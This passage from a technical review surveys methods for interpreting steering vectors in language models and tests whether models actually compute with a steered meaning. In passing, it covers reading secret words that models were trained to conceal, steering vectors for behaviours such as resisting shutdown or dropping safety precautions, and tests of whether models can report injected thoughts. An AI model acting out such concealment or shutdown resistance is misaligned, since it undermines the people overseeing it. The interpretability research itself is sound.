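Gemma reported injections far more often when only the prompt had changed than when an injection had actually occurred. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but also labelled trials with the changed prompt as injections. Offering "prompt manipulation" as a third answer didn't solve the problem. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified real injections 40.2% of the time, but classified them as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time and as neither 21.5% of the time.

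Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and it might have done better. They conclude only that success in the original test isn't enough to establish introspection, not that models lack it.

Their objection matters less for a Patchscope reading of "party". If a wedding vector and a prompt about weddings change that token's representation in the same way, both should produce the reading "wedding reception", and both readings can be faithful. Asking the model directly has a different weakness. The question is about the model's state in general, so the model could correctly report an injected thought about weddings even if the representation of "party" had hardly changed.

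## Do trained interpreters read steering vectors more reliably?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a language model to describe a vector patched into a prompt, which may be one reason an untrained interpreter falls back on its prior. Several research groups have therefore trained interpreters for this task. Trained interpreters are much more accurate, including on steering vectors, but training also gives them a new prior about what an answer should look like.

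### Training only the mapping

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only the mapping f, which transforms a vector on its way into the target prompt. In its simplest form,

f(h) = k · h + b

Here k is a single number and b is an offset vector that is the same for every h. For Llama 3.1 8B, they total 4,097 trainable numbers. A more flexible version multiplies h by a full matrix instead of k and has 16.8 million.

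The training data covered 49,637 topics from a list of important Wikipedia articles. For each topic, the researchers ran the model on "Tell me about" followed by the topic, saved the vector after layer 19 at the end of the prompt, and subtracted the mean over all topics. One could also steer with these vectors, since Lindsey made the ones for the introspection experiments in nearly the same way. Another language model wrote 6 to 20 short descriptions of each topic. During training, the researchers replaced the placeholder with f(h) in a question about the placeholder's meaning, and adjusted f to raise the probability that the unchanged Llama model gave to the right descriptions.

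They then had the model describe vectors for topics it hadn't seen in training. They counted a description as correct if its text embedding was more similar to the right topic's embedding than to any other topic's.

| Mapping | Trained on | Right topic ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 1.3% |
| Scale and offset | topic vectors | 79.4% |
| Full matrix and offset | topic vectors | 93.7% |
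| Scale and offset | feature directions, first set | 8.7% |
| Scale and offset | feature directions, second set | 8.4% |

In these figures, a topic counts as a success if any of six descriptions, generated at different patch scales, was correct. With only one description per topic, the full matrix still reached 82.9%, compared with 0.04% without training, so repeated attempts explain little of the gain.

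The last two rows show that a mapping trained on one kind of vector may do badly on another. The full matrix trained on topics described feature directions worse than the untrained model did. Only 22% of the texts generated to match its descriptions of one set of features activated the right feature, compared with 30% for the untrained model and 39% for the scale and offset trained on topics. The full matrix works best on the kind of vector it was trained on, but the scale and offset are safer for other kinds. A wedding vector made from contrasting texts probably resembles the topic vectors, but it's less clear that a steered state or a propagated difference does.

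### What the offset contributes

The offset alone accounts for about 85% of the improvement in one of the paper's measures, which sounds as if most of each reading were made up. The measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability of each token in the correct label. For feature directions, it fell as follows:

| Mapping | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 4.54 |
| Scale and offset | 1.79 |
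| Best mapping tested | 1.62 |

Adding the offset lowers the loss by 2.76 out of a total improvement of 3.22. For the topic vectors, the same calculation gives 80%.

But the offset is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about a particular topic. An interpreter given only the offset would produce the same description every time and be right for about one topic in 50,000. The 79% accuracy must therefore depend on the vectors. The offset works like an extra word in the prompt that indicates what kind of answer to give, and much of the loss depends on general features of the answer, such as how labels usually begin and how long they are.

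The risk becomes visible when the patched vector contains little information. Pepper and colleagues patched in a vector of zeros, so the model received only the offset. The version trained on Wikipedia topics answered "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A similarly trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described an Ebola outbreak in 1976. Both answers are specific and fluent, but neither came from information in the vector. Anyone who reads "party" with a trained mapping should also read a zero vector to learn what the interpreter writes by default.

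In another experiment, the researchers trained a mapping on labels written in capitals. At a low patch scale, all readings were in capitals, but only 12.6% of the texts generated from them activated the right feature. At an intermediate scale, these figures were 80% and 42.8%, and at a high scale 1.4% and 24.6%. The offset dominates when the vector is short and has too little effect to help when the vector is very long. With a trained mapping, the patch scale therefore also determines how strongly the patterns learned from the labels affect the reading.

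### Reading ordinary tokens

A vector for one topic is easier to describe than the representation of a token in a sentence, which contains many things. Pepper and colleagues tested the harder case with prompts like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato, and they checked whether a description of the model's vectors named him.

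They used 500 such questions and the mapping trained on topics. At least one of the trained interpreter's descriptions named the missing person or thing for 455 questions, compared with 282 for the untrained interpreter. But they generated ten descriptions at each of 20 token positions and 32 layers, or 6,400 per question. On questions both interpreters solved, the name appeared in only 4.3% of the trained interpreter's descriptions and 0.4% of the untrained one's. The names rarely appeared before the token that lets the model infer them, so most of the hits are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

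Many of the 640 vectors per question probably didn't contain the name, so the interpreter isn't as bad as 4.3% suggests. Still, if a single reading of a steered "party" doesn't mention a wedding, that is weak evidence that the vector contains nothing about weddings.

### Interpreters that answer questions

One can also train the interpreter. In *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt finetuned a copy of Llama 3 8B to answer questions about another copy's activations. A typical source prompt tells the model to imagine it is a pirate and asks what colour the sky is. The interpreter receives the activations and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". The dataset has 16,732 such items about goals, personas and information in the prompt.

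An interpreter could learn to answer by recovering the word "pirate" from the activations at that word. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes gave it only the activations from the question about the sky, not those from the instruction. Information about the persona can reach those tokens only through attention, as a wedding vector's effect reaches "party" in the attention-only run.

In the hardest test, the source model played one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the training data. The trained interpreter received activations from the user's messages only. It identified the scientist 77 percentage points more often than SelfIE did and 19 points more often than GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation, so the interpreter did more than recover the visible text.

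*Activation Oracles* extends this approach to about a million training examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask the interpreter to predict the text before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.
- 336,000 ask yes-or-no questions, for example whether a statement is true or a review is positive.
- 64,000 come from the LatentQA dataset.

For each activation v, the interpreter adds a vector to the placeholder's representation h after the second layer:

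h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* points out, it keeps only the direction of v. An activation oracle would therefore give the same reading for a wedding vector at any length. If it read the steered state instead, it could still detect a change in the steering strength α, because α changes that state's direction.

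One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, but most of its answers were still wrong. The interpreters learned to answer every question without expressing uncertainty, and the researchers note that the interpreters often guess.

Another test comes closer to reading a propagated difference. The researchers gave the oracle the differences between a finetuned model's activations and the original's, and asked what was happening in "this text". An agent then used the answers to infer what the finetuning was about. This agent did about as well as one given the Patchscope readings and steered text from Minder and colleagues' method, which needed roughly 100 trial runs per model to tune the steering strength. Both scored around 2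 out of 5, meaning they named the rough topic, such as finance. The oracle had never seen a difference vector in training, and half of the finetuning data was ordinary chat, which makes the effect of the finetuning harder to read. The result suggests that trained interpreters can describe differences, though only in broad terms.

### Writing an example instead of a description

The most direct test on steering vectors is from November 2026. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write texts that produce a given direction. They call it a MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel. For a wedding vector, it should write a passage that makes the original model's activations point the same way as the vector. The score for a text x is

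alignment(v, x) = highest cosine similarity between v and the vector at any token of x

The interpreter started as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. It was first trained on 8 million pairs of vectors and texts, in which half the vectors were ordinary activations and half were feature directions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for texts with high alignment, which was measured by running each text through the original Qwen model, a check anyone can repeat. The training needed no written descriptions and included no steering vectors.

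The test used two sets of steering vectors at layer 42. The first set had 334 difference-of-means vectors for text concepts from the AXBENCH benchmark, each computed from 48 texts that express the concept and 48 that don't. The second had 119 vectors for behaviours such as narcissism or resisting shutdown, each trained on pairs of statements, one that fits the behaviour and one that doesn't.

They compared the MAEM with three other ways of reading a vector.

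**Natural language autoencoders (NLAs).** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. One, the verbalizer, turns a vector into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to turn the description back into the vector. The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes this as an autoencoder with plain text as its bottleneck:

h → description → ĥ, with a reward for making ĥ close to h

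**The J-lens.** The logit lens treats a vector as if the remaining layers added nothing. As Gong, Huang and Wang explain, the J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
J-lens(h) = softmax(unembedding applied to the rescaled Jh)

The average covers many texts and includes effects on both the same token and later ones. The output is a ranking of single tokens. In the steering test, a language model summarised the ten highest-ranked tokens in prose.

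**Corpus search** finds the passages in 10 million tokens of web text whose activations align best with the vector. It needs no interpreter.

A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the results for one vector, normally eight texts, and had to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. For the text concepts, the nine wrong candidates came from the same genre. For the behaviours, the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites.

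| What the judge saw | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of J-lens tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Text from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts about the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Texts from the untrained model | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

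Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The differences between the MAEM and the NLA are within statistical error, but both did significantly better than the J-lens and corpus search.

The last row is the shuffled control, which measures how often the judge chose another vector's concept after seeing texts for one vector. It almost never did, and in 97% of the cases with text concepts it chose the concept that the texts came from. The texts therefore contain information about their own vector, and the judge isn't just picking the most plausible candidate.

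For the fifth row, the researchers added each vector at every position, had the model write from an empty prompt, and showed the judge the resulting text. Unlike Hiramatsu and colleagues' judge, this one saw no unsteered text for comparison. The steered text was a good guide to the behaviours, perhaps because those vectors were trained to change what a model writes. It was less useful for the text concepts. Its usefulness also depends on the steering strength. At a quarter of the main strength, the judge identified only 31% of the text concepts and 24% of the behaviours.

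### What a high score can hide

The 95.8% covers only some of the differences of means that the researchers tested. The MAEM's accuracy was 69.5% for 128 concepts about code and 42.1% for 38 about mathematics. With labelled texts, accuracy was still only 82.8% for code and 50% for mathematics, so some of the difficulty comes from the concepts or the judge. Over all 500 concepts, the MAEM identified 85% and the NLA 83%.

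Choosing from ten candidates is also much easier than naming a concept from scratch. For a vector about removing safety precautions to be more helpful, the MAEM wrote that Nikola Tesla regretted the restrictions the laws of nature place on machines. The judge recognised the behaviour in all eight sets of texts. Without a list of candidates, a researcher might have concluded that the vector was about engineering. The J-lens returned words such as "freedom" and "restrictions" for the same vector, and the judge chose the opposite behaviour.

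Concepts about form cause another kind of error. For "structured lists", all 64 texts from the MAEM were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge assessed them by content. A steering vector that changes the tone of "party" could be misread in the same way if the examples share a topic.

The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the benefit of training, because that model received the MAEM's prompt without the worked examples that a Patchscope normally uses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues separately tested a proper Patchscopes prompt on concepts that a text implies but doesn't state. The Patchscope produced the missing link in 19.6% of two-step questions, against 50% for the MAEM and 81.5% for the NLA. But they inserted the vector at layer 42, which had been the worst of the four layers in their earlier comparison. Training probably helps a lot, since Pepper and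 colleagues found a very large gain when both interpreters used the same prompt, but the exact size of the gain over a well-tuned Patchscope is unknown.

A text's alignment with the vector doesn't fully verify its content either. One question in that test asked for the capital of the largest island nation. The MAEM's texts correctly mentioned Indonesia, while the NLA's mentioned Australia or New Zealand, yet both sets aligned about equally well. In the MAEM's texts, the alignment was highest at the final word "at" and close to zero at "Indonesia". A high score means that some token in the text produces a similar vector, but any other word may be there by accident.

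The check could still be useful for steered states, though nobody appears to have tried it on them. Texts for ordinary activations reached an average similarity of 0.76 after subtracting the average activation, while texts for random directions reached only about 0.05. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. If no generated text came close to the steered state at "party", steering might have produced a vector unlike any that ordinary text would produce.

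### Useful descriptions with invented details

An NLA's description can identify the main concept correctly but add false details. For a vector made from texts with calls to action, the NLA correctly described promotional writing but added that it involved Dostoevsky and cryptocurrency. The judge still counted this as a success because the task was only to pick the concept.

The training objective helps explain such details. The reward depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the vector, so a false statement isn't penalized if it leads to a similar vector. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLAs make false claims about the source text at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour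 but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to describe the range of activations that fit a text, instead of a single vector. It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in invented details.

More training doesn't always make NLAs better for other purposes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrications. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued.

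Readings of "party" before and after steering could differ by chance because one includes an invented detail. If the steered reading mentions a wedding in Venice, "wedding" and "Venice" each need support from repeated readings and controls.

### Proposing concepts and scoring them separately

Concept Lens is the method by Gong, Huang and Wang that scores candidate phrases without using their generation probabilities, so nobody has to trust a fluent description. It needs only a light calibration for each model and works in two stages:

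1. **Propose.** The J-lens ranks possible first tokens, such as "black". The model then completes them into concepts such as "black hole", with the source text in the prompt.
2. **Score.** The model reads a fixed prompt that asks it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method averages the vectors from the sentence about Paris, subtracts what they normally contain, and compares the result with the vector under study.

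The second stage uses an unrelated sentence because a concept the model has just read leaves a trace in the tokens that follow. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so differences between these traces should come from the concept.

The researchers tested the method on five models, using 2,400 questions with an unstated intermediate concept. On average, the right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of questions, compared with 54.5% for a related lens, the R-lens, and 21.7% for an older method with a fixed list of concepts. When the right concept was added to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of questions, so the scoring works much better than the search for candidates. Replacing one concept's representation with another's during a run also shifted the model's answers towards those that fit the new concept.

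One Concept Lens example resembles a before-and-after reading. Two puzzles differ only in that one contains a contradiction, and the model gives the same answer to both. Concept Lens returns "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. So the method can reveal a difference between two vectors that doesn't appear in the model's output.

Gong, Huang and Wang didn't test steering vectors. To use their method on "party", one could collect candidates for the steered and unsteered states, combine them, and score the full list against each vector. Otherwise "wedding reception" might score higher after steering only because it wasn't a candidate before. The source text also influences the candidates, but it is the same in both runs and isn't used in scoring.

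### Does training change what is being read?

Finetuning an interpreter doesn't alter the vectors, because the source run still uses the original model. In *Activation Oracles*, the interpreter is the original model plus an adapter, a small set of trained additions to its weights, and the researchers switch the adapter off when they collect activations. But a finetuned interpreter no longer processes a patched vector with the same weights as the source model. It may have learned to decode information that the source model never uses, or to associate certain vectors with certain answers.

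Pepper and colleagues' mapping avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged, seemingly with little loss of accuracy. For comparison, they trained small adapters like those in *Activation Oracles* on the same data. The adapters identified 81.6% of the topics with a single description, compared with 82.9% for the full-matrix mapping. On one set of feature directions, 62.3% of the texts generated from the adapters' descriptions activated the right feature, compared with 59.2% for the simple scale and offset.

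A mapping with only a scale and an offset is also less able to learn shortcuts, because it treats every direction the same way. A full matrix could learn to turn anything festive into "wedding" if the training labels favored it, and a finetuned interpreter could do so even more easily. Reading a birthday vector would help detect this, as would training a second interpreter on data without weddings. If the second interpreter still describes the steered "party" as a wedding reception and the unsteered one as a social gathering, it can't have learned that answer from its training labels.

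## Does a changed reading mean that the model computes with the changed meaning?

Even if several interpreters agree that the steered "party" is a wedding reception, the model may not treat it as one when it continues the text. It helps to separate three claims about a piece of information:

- **Decodable:** an interpreter or a probe can extract it from a vector.
- **Effective:** adding it by steering changes what the model writes.
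- **Used:** later computation takes it as an input and works out what follows from it.

A reading of "wedding reception" is evidence that the information can be decoded, and a sentence about a bride is evidence that steering works. If the model used the information, it would also make inferences from it, such as that the party is in honour of two people.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

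*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, in models that process nested brackets, of information that is decodable but not used. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket is nested, how far apart brackets are in the nested structure, and which open bracket has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse. The two interventions aren't quite comparable, because removing the directions a probe finds may leave other copies of the information.

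A model can also give a wrong answer while its vectors contain the right one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Information can reach a model's output scores without changing its answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the information was lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which the right label is either 0 or 1. The model always gives label 0 a score of 0. It gives label 1 a score of −2 when the right label is 0 and −1 when the right label is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, but the right label can always be determined from its scores.

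### Changing a value that the model computes with

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task to distinguish whether steering makes a model compute with a changed value or only changes its answer. The model follows a series of moves through eight states, each with a visible part that has four possible values and a hidden bit. The order of the moves doesn't affect the visible part, but it does affect the hidden bit, because each move keeps or flips the bit depending on the visible part at that moment. The researchers used two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

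They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move. Then they tested it as follows:

1. Give the model the moves and a correct record of the states so far.
2. At the token that states the current hidden bit, edit the vector at layer 12 so that it represents the opposite bit. The visible token stays the same.
3. Check which hidden bit the model writes after the next move.

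The edit uses differences of means, as many steering vectors do:

h' = h + P(mean vector for the opposite state − mean vector for the written state)

The two states differ only in the hidden bit, and P restricts the change to a 16-dimensional subspace. Suppose the written bit is 1 and the edit changes it to 0. The correct next bit then depends on the move:

| Next move | Next bit if the model ignores the edit | Next bit if it uses the edited value |
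|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | 1 | 0 |
| Flips the bit | 0 | 1 |

The model's next bit matched the edited value in 80% of cases under the Q₈ rules and 91% under the D₈ rules. Edits of the same dimension in random or orthogonal directions produced a match only about 2% of the time, so they barely changed the original computation.

The edit could still just be pushing the model towards a particular answer, so the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the move. A fixed push towards 0 would give 0 in both rows of the table, but the model's answer changed with the move. It matched the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the alternative move for Q₈, and 68 points more often for D₈.

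Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying an answer from the inserted vector. They took the vector from a different text in which the hidden bit really had the opposite value, but where the next move led to a different result from the one the current move should give. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, so it was computing with the inserted value rather than copying an answer.

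The model passed these tests because of how the researchers trained it. They also tested the original Qwen model and a version finetuned on the same moves but only on final answers. In all three models, the hidden bit could be decoded perfectly at the edited token, since the bit is the token itself. But in the two comparison models, the edit affected the next bit no more than chance would. The results were similar with a Mistral model.

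In the Q₈ version, the researchers removed 94% of the edit's effect by blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the place where the model writes the next bit. In the D₈ version, they had to block four connections to remove 69%.

### Steering without recreating the natural state

The same researchers then asked whether ordinary steering works this way. They used function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating into Spanish. To build one, they wrote prompts with ten worked examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro", followed by a new word. They also made shuffled prompts, in which the examples' answers were mixed up. They selected the few attention heads whose outputs most improved the model's answers when inserted into shuffled prompts, and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts.

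In the Q₈ task, a function vector built on the same principle from the model's own state records produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The median cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.25, and most of the function vector lay outside the subspace that the direct edit used. Two interventions can therefore have similar success while making different changes to the same vector, although later layers might still convert one change into the other.

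In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate words into Spanish. If steering recreates the state a model naturally has during the task, copying that state from a correct prompt into a shuffled one should make the model perform the task. The function vector should also work when scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.

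The score for each intervention is

E = mean gain from the intervention / mean gain from the reference

where the gain is the change in log-odds between the right answer and an alternative. In the reference, the researchers replaced the last token's vector with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every layer after it. The results for 64 new prompts per model were:

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
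|---|---|---|
| Natural vectors at all remaining layers (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural vector at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's natural difference, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
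| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The natural vector at one layer and the function vector at natural length each produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The successful function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

In Llama, only the intended function vector had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, several other meaningful directions of the same length worked at least as well, though a random one was much weaker. The task-specific effect in Llama isn't enough to show that the model computes with the changed meaning, since the vector didn't recreate the natural state there either.

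The reference is hard to match because it includes the last layer, from which the model computes its next word, so it largely copies the answer itself. The one-layer copy may also have failed more because of its location than because of the task. The natural difference was small there, so the last token may hardly have represented the task yet. In that case, later layers could still read the shuffled examples through attention. The researchers acknowledge that the relevant state might be at other tokens, spread over several layers, or not computed until later.

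They also tested whether the model soon turns an added function vector into a lasting representation of its own. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, this removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Until then, the effect still depended on the added vector itself.

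In a further experiment, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. A vector that meant "choose the right answer" should have favoured whichever label stood for that answer. But the effect didn't reverse when the labels were swapped, and part of it stayed with the same literal label.

These are strong reasons not to assume that successful steering changes what the model computes from, but the main comparison covers only one task and one layer in each of two models. The researchers chose both settings because steering worked well there. A wedding vector made by subtracting average activations also differs from a function vector, so it could behave differently.

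### What one patched vector can miss

These experiments didn't use Patchscopes, but they suggest a limitation of the method, because a Patchscope also copies one vector from one layer. If steering changes the meaning of "party" through small changes at several layers and tokens, there may be no single vector that contains enough of the change to produce a reading about weddings. The analogy isn't exact, because the shuffled examples kept contradicting the copied vector, and nothing in a target prompt contradicts the patch. Still, a reading that stays at "social gathering" is weak evidence that steering has left the model's understanding of the party unchanged.

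The steered state may also be far from anything the interpreter normally processes. A steering vector 77 times as long as a natural change could easily hide the original "party". The interpreter might then describe the wedding vector correctly while the source model does something quite different with the combined state.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) seems to support this worry. It proves that a steered state almost certainly matches no state that any prompt could produce. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost never moves a state exactly from one point to another. The proof covers steering vectors made from differences of means. But even a tiny, harmless shift would miss those points, so the theorem doesn't show that steered states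 are far from natural ones.

Later layers determine whether a steered vector's distance from ordinary activations matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that these layers decode a vector less reliably the farther steering pushes it from ordinary activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) instead proposes that later layers pull a disturbed vector back towards a natural one, and that steering works by pushing the vector far enough that it ends up near a different natural one. If the second proposal is right, a steered state should be easier to read several layers after the steering vector is added than immediately after.

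The path along which steering moves an activation can matter as well as the distance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line produced output probabilities far from any that the model gives naturally. Steering along a curved surface fitted to ordinary activations kept the outputs much closer to natural ones. A wedding vector moves the activation for "party" in a straight line, so at some strengths it could produce an activation that corresponds to neither an ordinary party nor a wedding.

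### Steering that the logit lens can't read

A model may contain information without using it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a related question, whether effective steering involves information that is easy to decode. The tests covered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. The steering vectors were the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean activation on prompts without them.

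For each task and model, Nadaf asked whether steering produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases. The other question was whether the logit lens, applied to the unsteered run, ranked the answer's first token among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at any layer:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

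Nadaf found more cases where steering worked but the lens missed the answer than cases where the lens showed the answer but steering failed. Nadaf had expected the second kind. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, while the lens showed it at most 5.6% of the time.

Applying the lens after steering gave different results in different models. In the base Llama model, it still found the answer for capitals at most 7.8% of the time. In an instruction-tuned Mistral model, it found an object's colour 92% of the time, up from 1% before steering. Nadaf suggests that steering writes the answer into Mistral's vectors but changes the processing in Llama and Gemma less visibly. Even in Mistral, though, the lens's results for capitals hardly changed.

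Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. At the last layer, the lens matches the model's own output, so if the capital's first token isn't among the top ten there, the model is unlikely to write it next. But Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, so a reply such as "the city of Paris" would count as a success even though the lens would miss "Paris". In the task of naming a word's first letter, which accounts for three of the ten surprising cases, a short reply could contain the right letter by chance.

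Other findings don't depend on this mismatch. Some vectors steered with more than 90% accuracy, for example on the past tense, but the lens translated the vectors themselves into fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Anyone judging the vectors by these readings would have thought them useless. A small nonlinear probe found answers in five of the ten cases where the lens had failed. In one Gemma model, the probe's top ten predictions included the right first letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

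The probe did not find the answer in the other five cases, but three of them involved colours. Ten guesses cover most common colours, and the control probe did as well as the real one. The test therefore can't show whether the information was present in those three cases.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Across 24 matched pairs of concepts and five models, the logit lens predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For instance, the lens could read continents but not whether a number is odd or even, and steering worked well only for continents. But across concepts with different prompt formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

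The two results are compatible because the vectors were used for different tasks. Billa's vectors pushed the model towards one fixed word on every prompt, and the score was that word's probability. A vector that points along the word's output direction can raise this probability without changing any other computation. Nadaf's vectors had to make the model produce a different answer for every input, so they couldn't succeed just by making one word more likely. A good lens reading may predict whether a vector can make a word more likely, but it is less useful for predicting whether the vector can start a computation.

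A Patchscope might do better than the lens in Nadaf's cases, because the layers after the patch can process the vector further, although Nadaf didn't test one. But a vector for "name the capital" seems to encode an operation, so a target prompt such as "x is a kind of", which elicits a category, is unsuitable. Patching the vector into a prompt that ends with a new country and checking whether the interpreter outputs that country's capital would be more informative.

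### What attention heads copy

The refusal study by Cheng and colleagues offers a clue to how a vector that looks meaningless can still have a specific effect. Since steering worked mainly through the values that attention heads copy, the researchers calculated each head's direct response to a steering vector v:

contribution of a head = (v ⊙ g) W

Here g is the learned rescaling from the normalisation step, and W is the fixed matrix that maps the head's input to its output. The attention scores and the normalisation determine the size of this contribution to the residual stream.

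For two of the steering vectors, the logit lens showed no relevant words when applied to the vector itself. After the vector had passed through certain heads' matrices, the top words included several related to harm or prohibition. The researchers chose which of the top 20 words to display, so the others may not have been relevant. An interpreter could miss the relevant content if the vector is patched in after the layers with those heads. Patching it in earlier would at least let it pass through them.

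Removing the vector's direct contributions to the values reduced the steering effect by 47% on average, and removing its direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%. Since W doesn't depend on the text, each head maps the steering vector to the same direction whether the word is "party" or "talking". A large part of the steering effect could therefore come from adding a fixed direction, without the model reinterpreting any particular word. But later layers can also compute with what the heads have copied, so the result doesn't settle whether they use it as a new meaning.

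The team also traced the effect through the connections between a model's components. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Vectors made by three different methods worked through largely the same connections, although the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two steering vectors with different readings may therefore work similarly. The team tested only one steering layer per model.

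### Asking a further question

To test whether a model uses a changed meaning, researchers can ask it a question whose answer depends on that meaning. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this with models that process images and text. Asked a question about a Canadian flag, a model first answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers edited the parts of its activations related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", although the image and the question were the same. In another example, they changed Denmark to Jamaica, and the model's answer changed from the airport code CPH to SIN, but the correct code for Jamaica was KIN. Researchers therefore need to predict which answer the new meaning implies, not just check whether the answer changes.

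Researchers also need to distinguish computing with an inserted value from copying a result. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tests this with arithmetic problems. In one example, the original problem has an intermediate value of 2, to which the model must add 3. The researchers replace the intermediate state with one from another problem, where the value is 12 and the final answer is 11. The model should answer 15 if it uses the new value and 11 if it copies the other problem's result. The model's free answer changed in only 13 of 384 interventions, which gave no evidence that it used the inserted states as predicted.

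For "party", the predicted answers shouldn't be words about weddings, because the steering vector might raise those directly. They should also differ from question to question, like the results of the swapped moves. Suitable questions might be:

| Question about the party | Answer for a birthday | Answer for a wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Was it in honour of one person or two? | one | two |
| Would you expect the same celebration again next year? | yes | no |
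| Did the guests of honour sign an official document? | no | yes |

A vector that merely made "yes" more likely would change the last answer in the right direction and the one before it in the wrong direction. A possible test, which extends the before-and-after procedure, is:

1. Let the model read "Everyone was talking about the party and the meeting", adding αv only at "party".
2. Switch the steering off, but keep the stored keys and values from the sentence.
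3. Ask one of the questions in ordinary text and compare the log-probabilities of the two answers with those from an unsteered run.
4. Repeat this for the other questions, and with matched random and unrelated steering vectors.
5. Ask the same questions about the meeting.
6. Replace "party" with "wedding reception" in the text and ask the questions without steering.

The questions about the meeting test whether the new meaning is specific to "party". If the model also answers that the meeting was in honour of two people, steering has probably spread the idea of a wedding over the whole context. The prompt with "wedding" written in it tests whether the model can answer correctly and shows how large a shift to expect. The questions have to go to the source model, because in a Patchscope the layers after the patch could do the reasoning.

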